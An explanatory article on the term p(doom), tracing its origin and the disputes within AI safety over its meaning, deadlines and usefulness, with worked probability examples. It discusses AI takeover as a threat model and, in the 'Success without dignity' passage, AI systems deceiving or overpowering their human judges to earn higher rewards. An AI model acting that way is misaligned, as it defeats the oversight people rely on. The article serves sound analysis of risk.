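# P(doom) and its critics within AI safety

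## What p(doom) is and where it came from

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. People who give a figure often do not say what they would count as doom or by when it would have to happen.

Estimates of p(doom) range from almost 0 to almost 100%. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his below 0.01%, and thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave 25% in September 2025. Lists of estimates put Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. A few people define the event more precisely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee,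 gave a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years, as the Canadian newspaper L'Express reported, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of the same event above 10%.

The term began as slang within AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such outcomes. Some of the people there who most fear the catastrophe wish everyone would stop using it. Their objections are partly about probability and partly about the word "doom".

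A p(doom) is a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain is a little more likely than not might have a credence of 60% in rain. That number describes her belief given what she knows, and a neighbour who has just looked at the radar may reasonably hold a different one. Other probabilities come from counting, as when a physicist watches many radioactive atoms and measures what share of them decay in an hour. P(doom) can't be measured this way, because nobody can rerun the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work) and count how often it ends badly.

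Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if it rains on about three in ten of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. One rainy day after such a forecast isn't evidence that she is poorly calibrated, because calibration is measured over many forecasts.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing if another holds. Suppose a commuter thinks she has an 80% chance of being late if her train is cancelled and a 10% chance if it runs, and suppose the railway cancels it on 5% of mornings. Her overall chance of being late is then

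P(late) = P(late | cancelled) × P(cancelled) + P(late | runs) × P(runs) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.135,

or 13.5%. If she reports only the 13.5%, her listener learns neither how bad a cancellation would be nor how often one happens. The same goes for AI. Two people may agree entirely on how dangerous superintelligence would be if a company built it next year, and still give very different overall figures because one of them doubts that anybody will build it.

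### What could count as doom

"Doom" has no agreed definition, and people noticed this early. *Disambiguating Doom*, a post on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this argument takes place, lists several properties that might each qualify an event for the name. One is "gigadeath", the death of billions of people. Another is human extinction. A third is the loss of a significant fraction, perhaps all, of the moral value that the future could have held. Three outcomes matter most in the debate over AI:

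- Extinction is the death of all humans.
- Existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
- AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, whether or not humans survive.

These outcomes overlap a good deal and are easy to confuse. If a small sect used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone, that would be extinction, and so an existential catastrophe, but not an AI takeover. If a dictator used perfectly obedient AI systems to make his tyranny permanent, no AI would govern and everyone might still be alive, but it would also be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost most of what it could have become.

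Takeover is harder to classify. AI systems with alien aims might seize control but keep a human population alive. Most people in the field would count that as an existential catastrophe too, and they would usually be right, but it does not follow from the definition. The loss would not be permanent if humans won control back after fifty years, and it would hardly be drastic if the machines left people free to do nearly everything they would otherwise have done.

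So the only strict implication among the three is that extinction is an existential catastrophe. This is true by definition, so it depends on how the definition is worded. Bostrom's definition, as *Disambiguating Doom* quotes it, concerns the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life". Someone who expects machine minds worth caring about to outlive humanity could therefore accept that every human will die but deny that this would be an existential catastrophe. A war that killed four billion people, after which the survivors rebuilt, would be gigadeath but none of the three.

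### The history of the term

The earliest documented use of the term is by Tim Tyler, a programmer who was sceptical of high estimates. He says he began using it in about 2009, and on 25 May that year he commented beneath an essay by Yudkowsky on LessWrong: "I was wondering why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated." He suspected that people were seeking attention, and pointed to the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Century* got noticed for mentioning a probability of 0.5. Tyler was referring to the end of the world in general, with AI as one of many possible causes.

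By 2010 Tyler was applying the phrase to AI in particular. In a forum comment, he criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, which raised money to make future AI safe. He argued that anyone interested in "DOOM, or p(DOOM)" should not consult an organisation that needed the world to be at risk to have something to save it from. He added that the people most convinced of a high p(doom) would be the most likely to join. The phrase entered the forum as a jibe at people who later became associated with it. Readers voted the comment down to minus four.

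A LessWrong reader who searched for early uses found none between Tyler's comment of 2010 and the conversations that MIRI organised in late 2021. In those conversations, researchers debated at length in writing how hard it would be to align AI, meaning to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. According to that reader, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, used the term in one of them. MIRI dates Shah's exchange with Yudkowsky to 6–14 November 2021, and the log appeared the following March as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Nobody has established whether Shah invented the phrase, picked it up from Tyler by some forgotten route, or was repeating what people around him already said in private. The third seems most likely, because the phrase is so easy to invent. Anyone who writes P(A) for the probability of A and calls the bad outcome "doom" can come up with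 it independently, and several people may have.

The term's later spread is better documented. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That spring Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, left Google and began warning publicly about AI. By the summer of 2023, general-interest magazines and broadcasters were explaining p(doom) to their audiences. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard started a record label called p(doom) Records.

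Press accounts tend to simplify this history. L'Express, relying on a 2023 *New York Times* article, traces the first use to a Boston programmer in 2009, which fits Tyler, and says that Yudkowsky popularized the term. Many people in the field had the same impression. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* opens with its author admitting to having long assumed that Yudkowsky more or less coined the concept.

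Yudkowsky, who is often credited with the term, posted five objections to it in a thread on X. He wrote the thread after April 2022, since a reply to it discusses a post of his from that month, and by December 2025, when the full text was on LessWrong.

### The dispute over "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on April Fools' Day 2022. The post announced that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, and proposed that people working on it should aim to help humanity die with a little more dignity. One reply on LessWrong, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarised the post as arguing that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right thing to do is to maximise the log-odds of its survival.

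In a reply to Yudkowsky's thread, the LessWrong user orthonormal blamed this post for the habit Yudkowsky was complaining about. The user argued that if a well-known figure says he thinks of success in remote log-odds, people will predictably start asking one another for the number, but considered this an acceptable downside because the post had made the discussion more serious. Yudkowsky replied that he had been urging people to shift the log-odds, and that the post "at no point tried to give an absolute number".

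Whether that reply works depends on what log-odds are. If p is the probability of survival, the odds of survival are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the odds adds one bit, whatever the starting odds. A project that moves the odds from 1:99 to 2:99 raises the probability of survival from 1% to just under 2%, while one that moves them from 1:1 to 2:1 raises it from 50% to about 67%, yet both add one bit. Someone can therefore say that a project is worth one bit, and urge others to add another, without stating the probability of survival. "Death with Dignity" measured dignity in log-odds of survival.

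Yudkowsky is literally right, then. But the post also called survival unattainable, so readers could tell roughly how he rated humanity's chances without a percentage. It is not surprising that people wanted a more precise estimate.

A worse problem for Orthonormal's claim is that the term predates the post. Tyler's comments came more than a decade earlier, and Shah's reported use some months earlier. A participant in the later LessWrong discussion remembers people in the San Francisco Bay Area asking for p(doom) before "Death with Dignity" appeared, and found it annoying and pointless. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also approved in advance a comment under the post which said that believing p(doom) to be high "isn't a strategy" without explaining the term, so readers evidently already knew it. The post may well have made the question more common, but showing that would require counting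 uses before and after April 2022.

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* partly agrees with orthonormal but traces the practice further back, to a broader culture of putting probabilities on things. That seems the better explanation, and Yudkowsky's own past supports it. Years before he asked people to stop trading bottom-line probabilities of doom, he used one himself to set priorities. In an online exchange with the novelist Greg Egan, he said that the odds of badly made AI wiping humanity out were "easily larger than 10%". If they were under 1%, he said, AI would probably be the wrong place to spend marginal effort, and he would set it aside for other neglected dangers.

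### Critics and defenders

Many people object to p(doom) because they think the danger is imaginary or remote. LeCun, for example, disputes the size of other people's numbers, and would have no objection left if someone persuaded him that the true figure was 50%. Internal critics accept that the risk is serious but reject the number as a summary of what anyone thinks about it. Persuading them of a higher or lower figure would not change their objection, so their refusal to give a number does not imply that their estimate is low or high.

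Yudkowsky is the best known and most pessimistic of the critics. He objects to what the figure leaves out, how people arrive at it and what they use it for. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks, generally hates the question. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he declined to give it because he was not particularly confident in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". Isaac King, a LessWrong writer, published an essay on 1 January 2024 urging people to stop talking about p(doom), mainly because the term is ambiguous. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has focused on replacements, including a 2021 survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, which asked two questions that did not contain the word "doom".

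The defenders come from the same circles and mostly concede that the number is crude. Liron Shapira, who regularly asks guests "What's your p(doom)?" on his interview programme *Doom Debates*, grants that arguing over 30% versus 70% would waste time. But more than a third of his guests either object to giving a probability at all or give one far below 10%, and he thinks a host needs to find that out early. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and whose own figure is around 70%, argues that the phrase is catchy enough to get people thinking about a risk they would otherwise ignore.

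Others defend giving a probability without defending p(doom) as it is usually used. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* calls "What's your P(AI takeover)?" a totally reasonable question and says it would be crazy to discuss takeover risk without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. The post itself supports keeping p(doom) as a range, with a separate figure for what happens if someone builds superintelligence soon using current methods. Its main objection is to how much people fixate on p(doom).

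## One figure for several outcomes and deadlines

Two people who each give a p(doom) may be talking about different events. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists four things the number might mean. It might be the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years. Or it might be the probability that everyone dies shortly after someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person), or shortly after someone builds superintelligence. These four probabilities can be very different, and King says the number has about ten more possible meanings. He labels the post as speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter, and he didn't count how often people use each meaning.

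These probabilities differ because each depends on a different disagreement. Whether AI kills everyone within ten years depends heavily on whether large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can become AGI. Over two centuries that matters much less, since researchers would have time to try something else. Someone who estimates the chance of death given AGI can ignore when AGI arrives, but has to ask whether it would quickly turn into superintelligence. Someone who assumes superintelligence mainly has to ask how hard it is to align.

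Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within ten years and a 90% chance within 200. She thinks AGI has an 80% chance of leading to superintelligence, and that superintelligence has a 70% chance of killing everyone. To keep the sums short, suppose also that she sees no other way for AI to kill everyone, and that whatever follows AGI follows fast. Her probability of death is then

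- 70% given superintelligence,
- 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% given AGI,
- 0.9 × 0.56, or about 50%, within 200 years,
- 0.1 × 0.56, or about 6%, within ten years.

Any of these would be an honest answer to "What's your p(doom)?" Suppose a colleague shares her views about what happens after AGI but puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 90%, because he expects language models to get there soon. His p(doom) for the next ten years is then about 50%. If they compare his 50% with her 6%, they may well argue about alignment, even though they disagree only about when AGI will arrive.

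### The deadline

People who use the term assume very different deadlines. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the probability that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* describes p(doom) as the strength of someone's belief that a superintelligence will kill all humans "in the coming decades". One LessWrong critic of the term has met many people who assume five or ten years and others who assume the rest of the century.

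The deadline can change the figure enormously while the beliefs behind it stay the same. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% in every year, the chance of getting through n years is 0.99ⁿ, so

P(catastrophe within n years) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

A constant 1% annual risk amounts to about 5% over 5 years, 10% over 10 years and 63% over 100 years. Over 80 and 200 years, the ends of King's longer range, it amounts to 55% and 87%. With no deadline, as in Fridman's usage, it approaches 100%. A person who believed in this risk could therefore answer 5% or 87%, depending on the deadline, while holding the same view.

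The constant rate is only an illustration, since few people who worry about AI expect the risk to be spread evenly over the centuries. More of them expect it to stay low until someone builds very capable systems, rise sharply, and then fall if humanity survives. On that view, P(doom) is close to zero for any deadline before the dangerous period and nearly the same for every deadline after it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar point about the older scenarios in which one AI system improves very fast and gains a decisive advantage. Someone who expects this would give doom in the few years after AGI about the same probability as doom ever, so the choice between the two hardly matters. The commenter added that people now worry about a much wider range of threats, some of them slower.

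### Four answers from one person

Paul Christiano led OpenAI's language model alignment team and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In April 2023 he published a list of his probabilities for several bad outcomes, largely because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he quoted on a podcast. He wanted to distinguish between dying and having a bad future, since AI systems might take over without killing everyone. He also wanted to distinguish between dying from AI and dying from something else that AI has hastened, such as a more destructive war.

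*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a forum post that diagrams his figures, repeats the list in full. Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for still smarter systems that those systems build. He put the probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete, at 20%. That combines 11% for deaths caused by a takeover with 9% for deaths from other causes, such as war or terrorism. He gave 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. This is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass death and another 15% for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy. The 22% already includes the 11% for deaths in a takeover.

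The overlaps are easier to see if the same figures are split into outcomes that exclude one another:

| Outcome | Probability | AI takeover | Most humans die | Future irreversibly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, most humans die | 11% | yes | yes | yes |
| AI takeover, most humans survive | 11% | yes | no | yes |
| Most humans die for other reasons | 9% | no | yes | yes |
| Other irreversible damage | 15% | no | no | yes |
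| None of these | 54% | no | no | no |
| **Total counted as doom** | | **22%** | **20%** | **46%** |

Christiano's p(doom) is 11% if doom means a takeover that kills most people, 20% if it means most people dying for any reason, 22% if it means a takeover, and 46% if it means irreversible damage to the future. The difference between 20% and 22% is too small to mean anything, since Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he gives different ones on different days. The difference between 11% and 46% is meaningful. Irreversible damage to the future includes any takeover that kills most people, so on any day he must give it at least as high a probability.

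None of Christiano's figures is a probability of extinction. He told a commenter that by "most" humans he meant more than half. When he added up the 46%, he called the 9% "additional extinction probability", but he admitted this was imprecise when the same commenter questioned him. He had assumed that, where the cause isn't a takeover, most humans dying and all humans dying are about equally likely. A reader can infer only that his probability of extinction in those ten years was no more than 20%. The deadlines don't quite match either, because the takeover figure includes takeovers "some day further down the line" and the 46% covers only ten years. When asked, he said that almost all the takeover risk falls within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two.

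On the podcast *Bankless*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and spoke of "a 50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, which drew on a Business Insider report, put only the 50% in its headline. The quotation was fair, and the article also gave the 10–20% and said he thought the chance of most people dying was relatively small. But someone who saw only the headline would probably have concluded that one of ChatGPT's creators gave even odds on everybody dying. In his published list, the chance of that is at most 20%. The number in the list nearest to 50% is the 46%, and 24 of those 46 points come from outcomes other than AI takeover.

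The confusion also led people who knew the subject well to overestimate how much they disagreed. A commenter on Christiano's list put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80–90%, and had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. After reading the list, the commenter concluded that their views were closer than they had seemed.

### Agreement that sounds like disagreement

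In a comment on King's post, the LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov invented a conversation in which the same mistake goes uncorrected. Alice and Bob both think AI will very likely disempower humanity, and neither is particularly worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and says her p(doom) is 90%. Bob thinks doom means death, so he asks her why AIs would kill everyone. When she asks for his own figure, he says about 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob gives disempowerment a 5% chance, when he actually gives it 95% and accepts it as a consequence of building AI.

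Alice and Bob disagree about whether it would be acceptable for humanity to lose control. This is a question about values, and they could argue about probabilities without ever discussing it. Another commenter, TAG, objected that disempowerment isn't what "existential" means. Christiano replied by quoting Bostrom's definition, which includes any permanent and drastic loss of potential. He then advised against using the term in most public discussion, since he thought it would confuse more than it clarified. He thought it was usually better to name the specific outcome, such as extinction or AI takeover.

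Disempowerment is hard to classify partly because people value the future differently. One LessWrong post describes a future in which everyone who is born lives a very good life, but humanity misses out on 99.99% of the value it could have captured. A total utilitarian, who judges a future by the sum of wellbeing in it, would see this as an almost complete loss, because so many happy people would never exist. Someone who cares mainly about how well actual people live might see hardly any loss. These two could agree about what will happen and still report very different p(doom)s. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about extinction. The commenter thinks it might not be so bad if conscious machines replaced humanity and spread a rich culture through the universe, but that mindless machines or nothing at all would be a cosmic tragedy.

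A p(doom) figure can also leave the cause of doom unclear. Someone might report a high p(doom) because she fears bioterrorism, and a listener might think she fears AI. In a comment on King's post, a user called Ann asked whether p(doom) should include catastrophes unrelated to AI. She described a hypothetical world with a 0.5% chance that nature directly causes doom, a 5% chance that AI does, and a 50% chance that humans do whether or not AI exists. In that world, AI also has a 15% chance of preventing a doom that nature or humans would otherwise have caused. Ann doubted that any single number could convey all this, and King agreed that he had overlooked the problem.

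Even people who mean the same thing by doom and give the same figure may be expecting different disasters. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 how an existential catastrophe from AI would come about, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that such a catastrophe had happened and divided their probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. On average they rated the scenarios about equally likely, but individual researchers had definite favourites and disagreed about which was most likely. Such disagreement matters for policy because a law that would stop a sudden AI takeover might do nothing about a slow loss of human influence.

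### Defining the term

Some LessWrong readers think this ambiguity is easy to fix. One points out that people in real conversations rarely have to give a bare number. A speaker can say that by doom she means everyone dying within a generation of superintelligence, and that other bad outcomes are likely too. Another reader argues that "I'm worried about AI risk" is at least as vague as a p(doom) of 50%, and that nobody campaigns against saying it.

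The critic they were answering thinks the harm comes from ambiguity that nobody notices, and has no objection to remarks that are plainly vague. A listener who hears "I'm worried about AI risk" knows she has learned little and can ask for more, but if she hears "40%" she is likely to think she understands exactly what the speaker believes.

This is a good answer, because people define a word when they suspect that others will misunderstand it, and Alice and Bob each find the meaning obvious. Definitions also tend to get lost when others repeat a figure. Christiano named his outcomes on the podcast, but the headline still gave one number and the word "doom". A copy of Wikipedia's article at PrivacyTools lists the physicist Max Tegmark at over 90% and the forecaster Eli Lifland at roughly 35–40% in the same column. The article then mentions the criticism that readers often can't tell whether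 such a figure assumes that AGI exists. A speaker who defines doom as everyone dying within a generation of superintelligence no longer needs the word. She can give the probability of that outcome, which is what King wants people to do whenever they are talking to someone who understands probability.

A more modest defence is that the number can help sort people even if nobody defines it. *In partial defence of p(doom)* imagines asking an employee of a leading AI company for their figure. An answer below 1% suggests that the employee doesn't know the arguments, and an answer of 80% suggests that the conversation should turn to what somebody in that position ought to do. The post concedes that the figure isn't very useful between two people who already know the basics.

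Whether the sorting works depends on who is answering. It works for Christiano, since either 11% or 46% would place him among people who take the danger seriously but are far from certain of it. It fails badly for Bob, who answers 5% even though he believes humanity will almost certainly lose control. It also fails for some people the LessWrong critic claims to have met, who think AI may kill nearly everybody but put their p(doom) at about zero because they expect it to keep a few thousand humans alive for science or for trade with aliens. The test would classify them as people who hadn't heard the arguments.

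Some evidence suggests that the exact wording matters less than these cases imply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys of AI researchers reports that of four differently worded questions asked in 2023, three had a median answer of 5% and one had 10%. But all four were about extinction or something comparably bad, so the result doesn't show that people would give similar figures for extinction and for a takeover that most humans survive.

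### Asking about one outcome at a time

One remedy for a single number that covers several outcomes is to ask about each outcome separately. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a similar approach, which separated two causes of a single outcome. In May 2021, Bensinger surveyed about 117 people from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the funder Open Philanthropy, along with some people who had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that "the overall value of the future" would be far lower than it might have been because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research. He also asked how likely the same outcome was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

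Forty-four people replied, or about 38%. The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers ranged from one person's 2% or so on both questions to another's 98% and 96%. Some people gave very different answers for the two causes. One respondent gave 20% to too little research and 90% to unintended behaviour, explaining that enough research would be necessary but far from sufficient. If Bensinger had asked that person for a single p(doom), the answer might have been either figure.

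Specific questions also let him test his own beliefs about the field. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his research question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description (about 58%) did so. He thought the field had probably changed since he first made the prediction in 2017, but that the result also cast doubt on the prediction itself.

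The results are weak evidence of what the field believed, even in 2021. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Bensinger had just argued in public that the risk was high, which may have influenced respondents who had followed the argument. He warned that many answers came with caveats that the averages leave out.

Those caveats show that the questions were ambiguous even without the word "doom". One respondent pointed out that a future "drastically less" good than it could have been might be a wonderful one that falls short of something even better, or might be the destruction of the world, and answered 20% to both questions as a compromise. Another answered 50% to the question about unintended behaviour, but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading that left out futures in which AI never becomes very capable. A third answered 56% to the same question, but would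 have said 38% if taking it literally. Christiano, Hubinger and Shah had all commented on the wording beforehand, so careless drafting wasn't the cause. The ambiguity more likely came from the outcome itself, because "the overall value of the future" is far more open to interpretation than whether most people will be alive. Neither question had a deadline.

Christiano's outcomes are more concrete than a single number, but his list is harder to take in. *Graphical Representations* exists because its author found diagrams easier to understand than the text, and at least two readers of the original made their own to see how the outcomes overlapped. A list may also miss what actually happens. One commenter replied to Christiano with rough figures that gave 31% to some kind of doom (including 24% to AI takeover), 36% to things going fine, and 33% to futures that fit none of the commenter's categories.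 Anyone turning these figures into a single p(doom) would have to decide how much of that 33% to count.

Some more recent estimates also name their outcomes, though the ones here cover fewer than Christiano's. A reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, gave a p(doom) of 2.6%, defined as the odds that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The reviewer gave about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. The danger the reviewer thinks most pressing is that most of the value at stake could be lost in futures that are merely much worse than they might have been. Someone who heard only the 2.6% would miss both of these other dangers.

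Jacob Coxon's 10%, from September 2026, is narrower and covers only the death of all humans within ten years. It excludes takeovers that people survive and anything that happens after 2036. Because it specifies an event and a deadline, readers can compare it with Hubinger's figure without guessing what either man meant by doom.

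## What the figure assumes people will do

Coxon's 10% specifies the event and the deadline, but not what people do before then. Governments might ban the most dangerous AI research, regulate it lightly or leave it alone, and companies might slow down or race each other. Anyone who gives a single number has to guess how likely each response is and average over them, but few people mention those guesses. Yudkowsky's first objection to p(doom) is that a useful figure would be "action-conditional", giving the probability of catastrophe if people take a particular course of action. He also objects that people with the same number may have very different models of the problem.

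### Equal totals from different beliefs

Let D be doom, with the event and deadline fixed, and let a be a human response, such as governments signing a treaty that limits AI. If a list of responses covers every possibility, and no two of them can happen together, then

P(D) = Σ P(a) × P(D | a),

where Σ means adding up over every response on the list. The late commuter's 13.5% came from the same formula, with cancelled and running trains in place of human responses.

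Suppose Maya, Tom and Ines each put p(doom) at 30% and the chance that governments will sign a treaty at 40%. Maya thinks the risk is zero with a treaty and 50% without one. Tom thinks it is 30% either way. Ines expects a treaty to raise the risk, perhaps because less careful developers would ignore it and take the lead.

| | Risk with a treaty | Risk without one | Overall risk | Overall risk if a treaty becomes 50% likely |
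|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0% | 50% | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | 25% |
| Tom | 30% | 30% | 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 30% | 30% |
| Ines | 45% | 20% | 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 30% | 32.5% |

If these figures describe what a treaty would cause, Maya should campaign for it, Ines should campaign against it, and Tom has no reason to do either. Raising the probability of a treaty changes the overall risk by the size of the increase times the difference between the risk with a treaty and the risk without one. For Maya that difference is 50 percentage points, so making a treaty ten points likelier cuts the risk by five points. Anyone deciding what to work on needs to know this difference, and they can't work it out from the 30%. Tom may still think more alignment research would cut the risk a great deal, but showing that would take a different list of responses.

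Researchers who are equally alarmed disagree about what would help. Doom Debates' *The AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025) brought together Max Harms, who works at MIRI, and Jeremy Gillen, who used to. Both regard superintelligent AI as an imminent extinction threat. Harms thinks the most plausible way to build it and survive is to make it corrigible, which roughly means obedient and willing to let people correct it. Gillen doubts that corrigibility research would make superintelligent AI behave any better on an early attempt. They could not have found this disagreement by comparing their p(doom)s, which would have shown only that both were very worried.

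Harms says he detests the "P(doom)" meme, partly because he would rather people discussed the ideas than whether somebody has the right probability. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he answers a blogger's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Harms argues that if the reviewer means to show that the two are irrational for being so confident, the reviewer knows almost nothing about the experiences and starting assumptions behind their confidence.

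### Christiano's estimates with less effort

A reader asked Christiano whether his published probabilities allowed for attempts to prevent the catastrophe. He replied that they included the fact that "we will do our best". His 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build is therefore partly a forecast of what people will do to prevent one.

He also gave rough figures for what would happen if people tried less hard to prevent takeover. He first put the chance of takeover at 50% with no policy effort, against 22% with realistic efforts. He then corrected himself, saying that the 50% was for takeover by human-built systems if nobody tries to avoid it, so it should be compared with 15%, not 22%. If that lack of effort continued indefinitely, he expected AI to take over eventually, with a probability of perhaps 80–90% if nothing else went wrong first.

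On these numbers, realistic efforts cut the risk from human-built systems from 50% to 15%, a reduction of about 70%. Christiano's figure is as low as 15% because he expects people to do a good deal about the problem. Someone who heard only the 15% might wrongly conclude that the problem will probably solve itself and that people could safely do less about it.

He warned against taking the 50% too literally, because "no effort" isn't a fully coherent condition. He was imagining a world without new laws against dangerous AI, but where companies still wanted to make good products. They would also sell their systems to police forces and armies, which would use them to enforce the law and win wars. It is hard to say where the effort to avoid takeover begins, because a company that trains its model not to deceive customers is making a better product and may also be making a takeover less likely.

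*Success without dignity* makes this difficulty more concrete by considering AI systems that companies train partly by having humans reward good outputs. The danger grows if a system can earn higher rewards by deceiving or overpowering its judges. Companies have ordinary reasons to make the judging accurate, for example by breaking tasks into smaller parts or using AI systems to supervise one another, and fairly moderate investment might help a lot. The post still describes danger as likely by default. It also describes a low-effort condition, easier to understand than "no effort", in which the field of AI safety hardly grows from its present size, and says there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even then.

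Christiano was replying to a commenter who had proposed splitting p(doom) into two estimates, the probability of doom if society doesn't respond effectively and the probability that it does. The commenter put the first at more than 95% but wouldn't give a firm number for the second. They were discouraged by the world's handling of COVID-19 and the race between AI companies, and mildly encouraged by some reactions to calls for a pause in AI development. Since they were nearly certain of doom without an effective response, their overall figure depended almost entirely on the second estimate, which they found harder to make.

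Christiano thought the gap between his 50% and the commenter's 95% reflected a real disagreement, because he had little idea how hard the problem would be and the commenter was confident it would be very hard. He was probably right, but the two numbers also assume different things about what people will do. Christiano's assumes they do nothing, while the commenter explained that theirs covers anything people might try that turns out to be insufficient.

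A condition like that can make the answer true by definition. If "insufficient" only meant "failed to prevent doom", the probability of doom would be 100% whatever anyone believed about AI. The commenter avoids this by allowing that humanity might get lucky and survive with precautions too weak to rely on, but considers that very unlikely. Most of the disagreement about AI then becomes a disagreement about what precautions would be enough. The commenter expects that a small team will eventually be able to build superintelligence in secret without huge resources, and so thinks only "massive and draconian" measures would be enough. Someone who expects superintelligence to require enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, might think much weaker measures are enough.

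A better condition would not mention whether the precautions work. An example is "The United States and China ban training runs above a stated size by 2028." Anyone can check whether this holds before the outcome is known, and an optimist and a pessimist can both estimate the risk given that it does.

### Forecasts about people behind high and low figures

Other people's estimates also depend heavily on what they expect humans to do. In a 2023 forum discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, put doom at 70% and thought estimates below about 20% were very unreasonable. Another participant estimated 20–30% and expected people to make substantial efforts to avoid doom, but said they would expect doom if those efforts were small.

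Kokotajlo said that about two thirds of his hope came from the possibility that humans would coordinate not to build dangerous kinds of AI for several years, long enough to find a way out of the danger. He guessed that this was 20% likely. If we take him at his word, he has 10 percentage points of hope left for the other 80% of cases, so his probability of doom without such coordination is 70/80, or about 88%. That may not be very different from what the other participant would say about a world that hardly tried to avoid doom. They may have disagreed more about how people would behave than about AI, though the other participant also expected researchers to solve enough of the alignment problem to stop any single system from taking over.

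Kokotajlo's figure had recently been 85%, and when someone asked why it had fallen, he gave reasons that were mostly about people. Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio had warned about the danger, the public had received the warnings better than he expected, and leading AI companies were saying that regulation was necessary. He also mentioned some technical progress. Another forum member agreed that events were going better than their median prediction, but had become more pessimistic anyway, because much of their hope had depended on AI progress stalling or on humanity handling the risk exceptionally well, and both now looked less likely.

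Both had mostly been watching the same politicians and companies, but if they had reported only their new totals, a listener might have assumed they disagreed about a discovery in machine learning.

### The fatalism objection

Some critics think that stating a probability without saying how people will respond to the risk encourages them to give up. A commenter on King's essay wrote that p(doom) creates "a sense of fatalistic futility", as if the probability were a constant of nature. The commenter pointed out that the risk might be much lower under effective global regulation than if people did nothing.

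A critic on LessWrong developed this objection at greater length. If someone asks how likely you are to say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, an observer might sensibly give a probability, but you can decide whether to say it. The critic thinks that people who talk about AI in probabilities are acting like observers when they should be deciding, and that talking this way can change what happens. A man who tells his wife that they have an 8% chance of divorcing within five years may make divorce more likely, because she may take it as a sign that he isn't committed. If she replies that she thinks it's 14%, he may draw the same conclusion about her. Similarly, when the head of a company or country says they don't expect rivals to slow down, the rivals may reasonably infer that the speaker won't slow down either.

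The critic also argued that forecasts like these can have several fixed points, meaning forecasts that come true if everyone believes them. Suppose two AI companies will each slow down only if they think the other is at least 50% likely to do so. If each thinks the other has a 10% chance of slowing down, they both race, and if each thinks the chance is 90%, they both slow down. In both cases, what they expected happens. The companies can't work out which outcome to aim for just by being good at forecasting.

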